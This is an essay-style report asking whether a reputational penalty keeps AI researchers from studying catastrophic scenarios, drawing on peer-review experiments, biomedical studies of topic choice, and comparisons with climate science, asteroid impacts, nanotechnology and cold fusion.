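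Machine-learning conferences mostly reward new techniques and measured results, and few of their papers discuss consequences of any kind. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), examined 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. Only 15 connected their project to a need in society, and just one discussed its potential for harm. Because such papers so rarely mention any harm, their silence about catastrophe isn't evidence of a special taboo. The papers date from 2008–09 and 2018–19, however, and conferences have since begun to ask for statements about societal impact.

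Computer scientists also write a growing share of the work on AI and society. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024, many of them preprints. They trained a program to recognise sentences about ethical values or social problems. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers produced 49.0% of these sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars (but no natural scientists) fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

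This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the experience of Raman and colleagues, that the field looks down on all discussion of consequences. But Markus and colleagues included health care, hate speech and misinformation among their social topics, so a field could score highly without mentioning an extreme scenario. The decline of the social scientists may matter more, because whether very capable AI led to disaster would depend partly on how governments, companies and voters responded, and computer scientists have no special training in that.

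Extreme scenarios have become respectable in official research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control over AI among the problems that most need research. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics, government institutes and frontier labs. ETO's rules would exclude the document from its count because it is a research agenda.

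### The missing comparison

A small share of papers doesn't prove distortion, because no count shows what researchers would have chosen to study without the penalty. Suppose 50 researchers in one field each want to write a paper about extreme scenarios, but 45 give up for fear of how their colleagues will react. In another field, only five want to write one, and nobody discourages them. Both fields produce five papers, so counting papers would miss the 45 that the first field lost.

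Even in the first field, losing the 45 papers would be a distortion only if they were worth more than what their authors wrote instead. Under the allocation model, that depends on how much weight extreme scenarios deserve, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Someone who thinks they deserve a tenth of the field's effort will find 0.25% far too low, while a convinced sceptic may find it too high.

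All these totals count only published papers, so Growiec and Prettner's article would appear once, without its eight rejections. Counting rejections too would help a little. ICLR publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews, so someone could check whether papers on extreme scenarios receive lower scores than equally well-supported papers on other subjects. That would measure how reviewers treat the papers they see, but not how many researchers had already decided to write about something else.

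## Experiments and natural experiments on what scientists choose to study

Experiments and natural experiments can provide the comparison that counts of papers lack, because one thing changes while the rest stays the same. In an experiment the researchers make the change, and in a natural experiment an outside event does. Most of the relevant studies come from biomedicine, where public records of grants and papers are unusually detailed. They test whether eminent scientists, reviewers and funders can steer research, but they don't test whether anyone has steered AI research away from extreme scenarios.

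### When a leading scientist dies

If researchers avoid a subject because an eminent person dominates it, more of them should take it up after that person dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using the deaths of 452 leading life scientists who were still active in research when they died between 1975 and 2003. Their median age at death was 61, and about two-fifths died suddenly. Such deaths make a good natural experiment because they are usually unrelated to how promising a subject is.

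Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm that groups articles by their wording and keywords to find 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Former co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, they would publish about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else would publish about 97 instead of 89.

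The extra papers came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The number of papers that ended up in the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number of rarely cited papers did not clearly change.

Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to shut anyone out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging an eminent scientist was enough to discourage outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by about 18% after the death of a scientist who had raised more grant money than the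 median, compared with 1% after the other deaths. These outsiders resemble the hypothetical junior researcher who drops a project because she expects it to hurt her reputation, although nobody has threatened her.

The largest influxes of outsiders came in subfields where the scientist's research had been losing momentum, and where outsiders should have had the most left to find. This counts against the possibility that they had stayed away out of prudence rather than fear, because they expected a brilliant competitor to reach the best results first. Azoulay and colleagues also found that fewer outsiders arrived when surviving co-authors sat on grant panels or often wrote editorials, but some of these differences could be due to chance.

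Science as a whole may not have gained from the newcomers. They didn't publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, and suggest that gatekeeping may help a young field agree on assumptions and methods. They also warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently.

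A leading scientist's death is informative because it changes who leads a subject without changing the technology. AI has no equally clean case because Bengio and other eminent researchers spoke out about extreme scenarios only after ChatGPT was released, which makes their influence hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

### How reviewers treat unusual ideas

Researchers who aren't deterred still have to persuade reviewers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied how reviewers scored proposals in a real competition for research grants on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and had each score 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a scale of 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing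 them.

Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian assign standard medical keywords to each proposal, then measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They found that, other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, which is about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and at the conventional end of the scale a little more novelty raised the score.

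Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but could not randomise novelty, so the most novel proposals may have been worse. The researchers controlled for topic, length and the author's publication record, which limited this analysis to 689 scores, and they concede that novelty may be inseparable from poorer prospects.

Reviewers didn't know the authors' names, so a low score couldn't reflect their opinion of a particular person. Boudreau and colleagues also found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. They think reviewers misjudge very novel ideas by relying on knowledge that doesn't apply to those ideas. If reviewers at AI conferences do the same, papers on extreme scenarios could get low scores even if nobody thinks less of their authors. Hiding authors' names would not help, because reviewers would still be reacting to an unfamiliar idea.

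The evidence about expertise is firmer because reviewers were assigned at random. Those whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because they noticed more of its faults. An author whose paper is reviewed by specialists in extreme scenarios can therefore expect better-informed reviews, but not necessarily more favourable ones.

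These scores can determine what people go on to study. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that scientists abandon a third to a half of their rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them.

Novel work that gets published may have to wait for recognition. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied papers that combine existing knowledge in unprecedented ways. Such papers make up 11% of all papers, according to NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science*. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), a summary of their results, reports that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) than comparable non-novel papers.

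VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science* reports that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited for the first three years. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their advantage kept growing. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. A hiring committee that looks at a candidate's last three years of work would therefore see novel papers before their citation advantage appears.

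Even in the long run, the reward is small for any one author. Social Science Space reports that a highly novel paper has 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than a comparable paper. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, the novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so it too will almost certainly miss the top 1%. A field that publishes thousands of papers benefits from the extra highly cited ones, but a researcher who needs a job in three years has little reason to take the risk. If reviewers are harsher on novel papers, the published ones will be better than average, and the 40% figure may overstate how well novel ideas do in general.

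Wang, Veugelers and Stephan also found that novel papers were highly cited only outside their own fields. If this holds for papers on extreme scenarios, economists and philosophers may admire work that does little for its author's career in a computer science department.

However, an idea can be novel or disreputable without being both. I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, so a paper that repeats it today is hardly new, though it might look odd at a machine-learning conference. The studies of novelty show how reviewers and readers treat unfamiliar combinations of ideas, but perhaps show less about how they treat a familiar idea they think is foolish.

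### The luck of the draw at AI conferences

The best-known experiments on peer review in AI measure how much acceptance depends on chance. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS programme, had two independent committees review the same tenth of the submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment, with some changes, in 2021. The committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference reviewed everything again.

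Two committees can disagree about 23% of papers and still differ on half of those they accept, because both reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100. If they disagree about 23 papers, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, which is about half its list. Committees that picked papers at random would disagree about 35, so the real ones did better than chance, but not by much.

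Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reanalysed the 2014 data and used a simulation to trace the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective judgements. Submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, but the similar results in those years suggest that this growth didn't make decisions much more arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues expected decisions to become more arbitrary if the conference accepted a smaller share of papers.

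Bad luck of this kind affects papers on every subject, so it isn't a penalty for discussing extreme scenarios. But it can make a mild prejudice harmful. Suppose a paper needs the support of two out of three reviewers, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of supporting a good paper on an ordinary topic. The paper then has a 65% chance of acceptance. If one reviewer in five rejects anything about extreme scenarios and the rest are fair, an equally good paper on that subject has a 48% chance of support from each reviewer and a 47% chance of acceptance. A doctoral student who submits three such papers has a 15% chance of having all three rejected, compared with 4% for three papers on ordinary topics.

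She would also find it hard to learn whether the prejudice exists. If she initially thought it 50% likely, one rejection should raise that only to 60%, because reviewers also reject many good papers on ordinary topics. She could therefore mistake bad luck for prejudice, or the reverse. Growiec's seven desk rejections are hard to interpret for the same reason.

The NeurIPS organisers wanted to measure consistency, not reactions to particular topics. To measure prejudice, they could send reviewers the same paper with two different introductions, one presenting the work as a way to prevent a catastrophe and the other as a way to make products more reliable. If the catastrophe framing lowered reviewers' support from 60% to 48%, about 270 reviews of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Researchers could test hiring similarly by sending committees matched applications that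 differ only in how the candidate describes her work. None of the experiments discussed here varied the framing this way, so they don't show whether reviewers and employers in AI react to extreme scenarios as such.

### What it costs to change subject

Researchers may also avoid extreme scenarios because they already work on something else. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to make biomedical scientists change direction. The NIH sometimes reserves $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists' decisions to apply with how close their earlier work was to the topic, and inferred from this how much grant money would make up for a given change of subject.

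*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019), a summary written before the study appeared in a journal, reports that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in grants to change the content of her research by 30%. This money would fund the research rather than pay her personally, but it is far more than the NIH's common grants provide. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to earlier work mattered much more than money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

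Myers also checked whether the grants changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a funder who wanted a lasting change might have to keep paying for it.

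At $4 million each, the $20 million that the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy offered for safe learning systems in 2023 would shift the research of only five established scientists by 30%. The real number is probably higher, since a machine-learning researcher has no biology laboratory to replace when changing subject, and most recent conference papers on AI safety had no specialised funding. Even so, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than cover the additional cost.

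If changing subject is hard in AI as well, ordinary specialisation could explain much of the neglect of extreme scenarios. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed gave reasons of this kind, mentioning other priorities and skills. A social penalty would make no difference to them, because they would not change subject even without one. It would matter most to doctoral students choosing their first subject and to researchers whose work is already close to extreme scenarios. Students have little specialised work to give up, but they also have the most to fear from colleagues' opinions. If a penalty pushes them towards another subject, the difficulty of changing could keep them there long after the penalty has gone.

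### Whether the subject crowds out present harms

Some people argue that discussing extreme scenarios, however likely they are, distracts from the harm AI already does. A reviewer who believes this could discourage a paper on extinction without doubting its conclusions.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it, and this draws attention away from current harms. The paper disputes both steps. It argues that ChatGPT may have increased investment, which then made people more worried about existential risk, and that more investment need not distract anyone from present harms. It grants that prominent technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could be a distraction. But it argues that talk of existential risk may not be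 what made them prominent, and that companies have been showing strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

The argument is more persuasive when it concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. This could happen without any hype or bad faith. If a parliamentary committee has ten meetings and devotes eight to superintelligence, only two remain for biased hiring software, even if every member thinks bias is important. People denied jobs because of the software probably had little say in the agenda.

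In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from AI's current harms. Those who read about it became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. So the public doesn't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, but Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not researchers' effort or funders' spending. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but researchers have limited time, so more research on extreme scenarios would probably displace other work, as the newcomers' papers did in biomedicine.

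Research on extreme scenarios would not necessarily displace work on present harms. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, only about 3.5% of papers at twelve conferences matched their keywords for AI ethics. If 100 researchers moved to extreme scenarios from each subject in proportion to its share of papers, three or four would come from ethics and the rest from subjects such as computer vision or faster training. More would come from ethics if researchers mostly move between neighbouring subjects, as Myers's results suggest, and if ethics is close to the study of extreme scenarios. A funder worried about this could reserve money for research on present harms, which would protect that work without penalising anyone for studying extinction.

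## Comparisons with other sciences

Researchers in other fields have also risked their reputations by discussing extreme possibilities, and in some of those fields later evidence showed whether their critics were right.

### Climate science

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists, whom critics often accuse of alarmism, more often underestimate climate change than exaggerate it. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperature projections were more accurate, and the IPCC's first report predicted too much warming. Brysse and colleagues suggested that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones,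 a habit the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama".

One of their cases shows how being penalised might lead scientists to form this habit. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused people at NASA of wanting to create a panic, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research", much the same phrase that Waldrop had used at the AI meeting in 1984. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue any more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

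Most of these attacks came from outside science, whereas the suspected penalty in AI comes from colleagues. Brysse and colleagues think the outside attacks worked because scientists already valued restraint. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many climate outcomes scientists' best guesses were more severe than the IPCC's published figures. If he was right, some scientists were hiding their real opinions, though Shanklin was speaking partly for others.

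Their other main case concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet. When the IPCC wrote its 2007 report, parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than available models could explain. It left future changes in ice flow out of its figures and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible at the time, and Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true.

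RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, doubted the theory. It attributed such examples to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, which is a version of the explanation that researchers lack usable methods. An author who can't calculate how fast the ice will flow may leave it out even without fearing anyone's reaction. The blog also said the theory offers a convenient way to dismiss scientists who doubt "a particularly exciting doomsday mechanism". People who worry about AI can likewise misuse talk of a taboo to dismiss sceptics.

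There is also evidence that climate communication leans towards drama. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's six assessments and ten British and American news outlets. Both the IPCC's summaries and the press leaned towards the more severe end of the underlying evidence, while staying within the ranges the IPCC accepted. The study compared the summaries with the technical chapters, not with what later happened, so the chapters could still be too cautious. But scientists who dreaded seeming dramatic are unlikely to have written such summaries.

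### Probability and attention

Climate science comes closest to having measured the gap between how likely an extreme outcome is and how much attention researchers give it. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted how often IPCC reports mentioned each temperature, then compared the counts with one published estimate of how probable each level of warming was. If carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more would have a probability of about two-thirds, but it received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more would have a probability of 10%, but it received less than 1% of the mentions.

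The comparison assumes a concentration of 700 parts per million, which many scenarios without much climate policy reach by 2100. If the chance of reaching it were only one in five, and lower concentrations added nothing to the probabilities, warming of 3 °C or more would have a probability of about 13%, close to its share of the mentions. The probability of 6 °C or more would be 2%, still more than its share. Jehn and colleagues found that probability and attention matched only at about 450 parts per million, or 550 if they left out a special report on 1.5 °C. The concentration in the atmosphere was already above 410 parts per million.

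Counting mentions is a crude way to measure research, because many mentions of higher temperatures referred to something other than global warming, such as local heat in the Arctic or the best water temperature for salmon. A follow-up paper, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), checked 60 mentions of each temperature. Between 70% and 90% of mentions up to 4 °C concerned a change in the global average, compared with 10–40% of those above 4 °C. The raw counts therefore make high warming look better studied than it is.

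The follow-up also found that the IPCC's first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C, but in the sixth only 14% of mentions were of warming above 2 °C. Nearly half were of 1.5 °C, and excluding the special report barely changed that. Jehn and colleagues thought the most likely cause was the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments set goals of 1.5 °C and 2 °C. A reader objected that the IPCC may have discussed those goals more often while the research stayed the same.

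Fear of seeming alarmist can't explain most of this gap, because much of the neglected range is undramatic. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that a new scenario based on current policies gives a median warming of 2.8 °C by 2100, with a range of 2.1 °C to 3.7 °C. These figures imply a more than 95% chance that warming exceeds 2 °C, and about half the probability lies between 2 °C and 3 °C. Scientists don't risk ridicule by discussing warming of 2.5 °C. Governments asked the IPCC about lower temperatures, and it reported on those.

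### Extreme inputs and extreme outcomes

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called for research on whether climate change could cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They wrote that the closest attempts to study how climate change could cause such a catastrophe were popular science books. They blamed this lack of research on the Paris goals, the culture of least drama and the difficulty of analysing crises that spread from one system to another. Their agenda would cover mass extinctions, the causes of mass death, the weaknesses of societies, and how these dangers combine with others such as war.

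The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their article and, two months later, a reply by Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that science neglected them. About half the mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts were of the highest-emission pathway (RCP8.5 in its older version, SSP5-8.5 in its newer one). Coal use grows fivefold by 2100 in this pathway, which they thought implausible. They worried that more work on catastrophe would crowd out research on likelier futures.

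Both counts can be correct. A paper on fish stocks under RCP8.5 adds to the count of extreme scenarios, but it needn't mention a temperature and doesn't cover famine or war. Kemp and colleagues answered that the pathways describe only emissions, and that using one is no substitute for assessing extreme risks. They seem right on this point. Researchers can publish thousands of papers that assume extreme emissions but very few that follow the consequences as far as a catastrophe. Similarly, many AI papers examine what powerful models can do, but few examine what might happen to a society that relied on them.

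Burgess and colleagues also gave an example of the harm extreme predictions can do. Mistaken forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities, this example is a better reason to restrain governments than to restrain researchers, and more research might have exposed the mistake.

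In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the scenarios that climate modellers will use next, and dropped the highest pathway as implausible. According to Hausfather and colleagues, RCP8.5 had always been a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy. But many people presented it as business as usual, partly because the researchers who built the scenarios communicated poorly with those who used them. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, President Trump declared that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had to point out that the paper wasn't its own.

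Climate science was too cautious about sea level and not careful enough about its worst emissions scenario. That scenario has been dropped, but warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the programme that coordinates the models. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance at about 2% under current policies.

### Asteroid impacts

Astronomers who warned that an asteroid could devastate the Earth called the usual response the "giggle factor". Geologists also distrusted such ideas, because they had learnt to explain the Earth's history by slow processes and to be suspicious of sudden catastrophes. Few people worked on the danger, and those who did had trouble getting officials to take them seriously.

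In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported in *Science* that a thin layer of clay from the time of the dinosaurs' extinction contained far too much iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth. Many palaeontologists objected, often because they thought the fossils showed a gradual decline. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate, was contemptuous in return, comparing palaeontologists to stamp collectors. But other researchers could test the claim by looking for iridium in rocks of the same age elsewhere, and in 1991 researchers identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico. Most scientists now accept the impact as a main cause of the extinction, though some still think volcanoes played a large part.

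An impact 66 million years ago didn't prove that impacts were a danger worth spending money on today. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Politicians could watch the kind of event that astronomers had been describing. Congress had asked NASA in 1990 to study the danger, so the comet probably sped up a change that had already begun.

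Astronomers could also count the objects. In *Nature* in 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison put the chance of a collision with an object about 2 kilometres wide at one in 10,000 over the next century. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and by about 2011 it had. None of those it found was on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. Finding and ruling out 90% of such asteroids cuts the risk from them to about a tenth of the original, or one in 100,000 on Chapman and Morrison's figure. The subject's respectability led to research that lowered estimates of the danger. In 2022 NASA also tested a defence by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed its orbit around a larger one.

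### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers that would build things by joining molecules in precise positions. They could make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. He also described how runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". He worked out much of the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), but nobody had built an assembler or knew how to build the first one.

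Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He said that controlling a chemical reaction would mean controlling every atom near it, that there was no room for that many mechanical fingers, and that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already assemble molecules without them, using enzymes and ribosomes (which make proteins). In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. Drexler said his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children".

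Smalley's technical objections were fair criticism, whether or not they were correct. His remark about children concerned the effect of Drexler's ideas on the public, and he made it when nanotechnology researchers had a great deal of government funding to protect. The American government had started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, and little of its money went to assemblers. Most went to new materials, electronics and medicine, which could produce results sooner, so a funder with no opinion of Drexler might have made the same choice.

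In 2006 a committee of the American National Research Council reviewed Eric Drexler's idea of molecular assemblers, machines that would build products atom by atom. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would eventually perform, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. No large American programme followed. The idea wasn't completely excluded from funding, since a British research council funded the physicist Philip Moriarty to try building carbon structures atom by atom. Protein design, which Drexler had suggested in 1981 as a first step, also flourished and was recognised with a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though its success doesn't show that assemblers would work.

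We still can't say whether Drexler's critics were right about the technology. Withholding money from it avoided some waste if it was impossible, but the field may have missed something important, or delayed something dangerous, if it was possible. Drexler himself later played down grey goo, writing with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that useful factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

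### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, to drive the deuterium into a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than chemical reactions could account for. If they were right, the world might have a cheap and almost unlimited source of energy.

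Other researchers could check Pons and Fleischmann's claim of cold fusion within weeks. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the usual way, about half the reactions release a neutron, so each watt of heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Someone standing a metre away would receive a lethal dose within an hour. Pons and Fleischmann were unharmed, so either the heat had another source or an unknown kind of fusion was taking place. Teams at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell looked for heat and radiation and found no convincing sign of fusion. Others reported positive results, but nobody found a procedure that worked reliably in other laboratories.

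Some of the criticism was personal. At an American Physical Society meeting that May, the physicist Steven Koonin spoke of the chemists' "incompetence and perhaps delusion". But by then critics could also point to failed replications. Later that year, a panel for the US Department of Energy advised against a special programme but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments through the normal channels. The subject still became disreputable, and its remaining supporters held their own conferences.

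Thirty years later, Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a new investigation funded by Google. About 30 researchers had looked for cold fusion under several conditions and found no evidence of it, so the original rejection still looks correct. But Berlinguette and colleagues argued that the stigma had also kept people away from useful neighbouring questions, such as how much hydrogen a metal can absorb and how to measure small amounts of heat under difficult conditions.

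They had an obvious reason to stress these by-products, as they had found nothing else. Almost any well-funded project in materials science produces some, and the same money might have achieved more elsewhere. But there has been at least one interesting result since. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that using electricity to load palladium with extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion by about 15% when they bombarded the metal with deuterium ions. The apparatus used far more energy than it released, and the result doesn't support the 1989 claim. It does suggest that a field can be right to reject a claim and still avoid too much related research.

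### What researchers could measure

Experts mocked the people who made the asteroid and cold fusion claims, but measurements settled the first dispute in the claimants' favour and the second against them, so the mockery was no guide to who was right. Sceptics and believers could agree in advance that iridium, a crater or a trillion neutrons would count as evidence, and existing equipment could detect them. Nanotechnologists had no assembler to test and no agreed first experiment, so their dispute ended without a result.

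The cost and duration of testing also mattered. A laboratory could attempt cold fusion in a few weeks on a modest budget, so even a disreputable claim got a hearing. When a test takes longer, a mistaken penalty can last longer too. Eleven years passed between the iridium evidence for an asteroid impact and the identification of the crater, and sea-level projections for 2100 will take most of a century to check.

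AI research resembles climate science in some ways and nanotechnology in others. Researchers can measure what current models do, as climatologists measure temperature, and have used those measurements to correct some of their forecasts. For the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave, they can't measure the danger as astronomers can measure the danger from an asteroid. People's opinions also don't affect an asteroid, whereas AI researchers help to create the systems they worry about. A successful experiment on a molecular assembler might likewise have brought the danger closer, so researchers in both fields can have a reason unrelated to reputation for avoiding some experiments.

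As with Russell's story of Rutherford and atomic power, we should be careful about drawing a general rule from cases that people chose to remember. Suppose scientists dismiss 1,000 strange claims, of which 10 are true. If writers retell the stories of five true claims and five false ones, half the famous claims will be true, although only 1% of the dismissed claims were. A researcher who compares herself with Alvarez and a critic who compares her with Pons and Fleischmann are both choosing from the famous cases.

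There is also a bias in the other direction, because a true claim that scientists dismissed so thoroughly that nobody ever tested it now looks the same as a false one. Similarly, AI winters are hard to use as a precedent because nobody knows which of the cancelled projects would have worked. The four fields here were also chosen to include both good and bad rejections, so they can't show how often a scientific community rejects claims it shouldn't.
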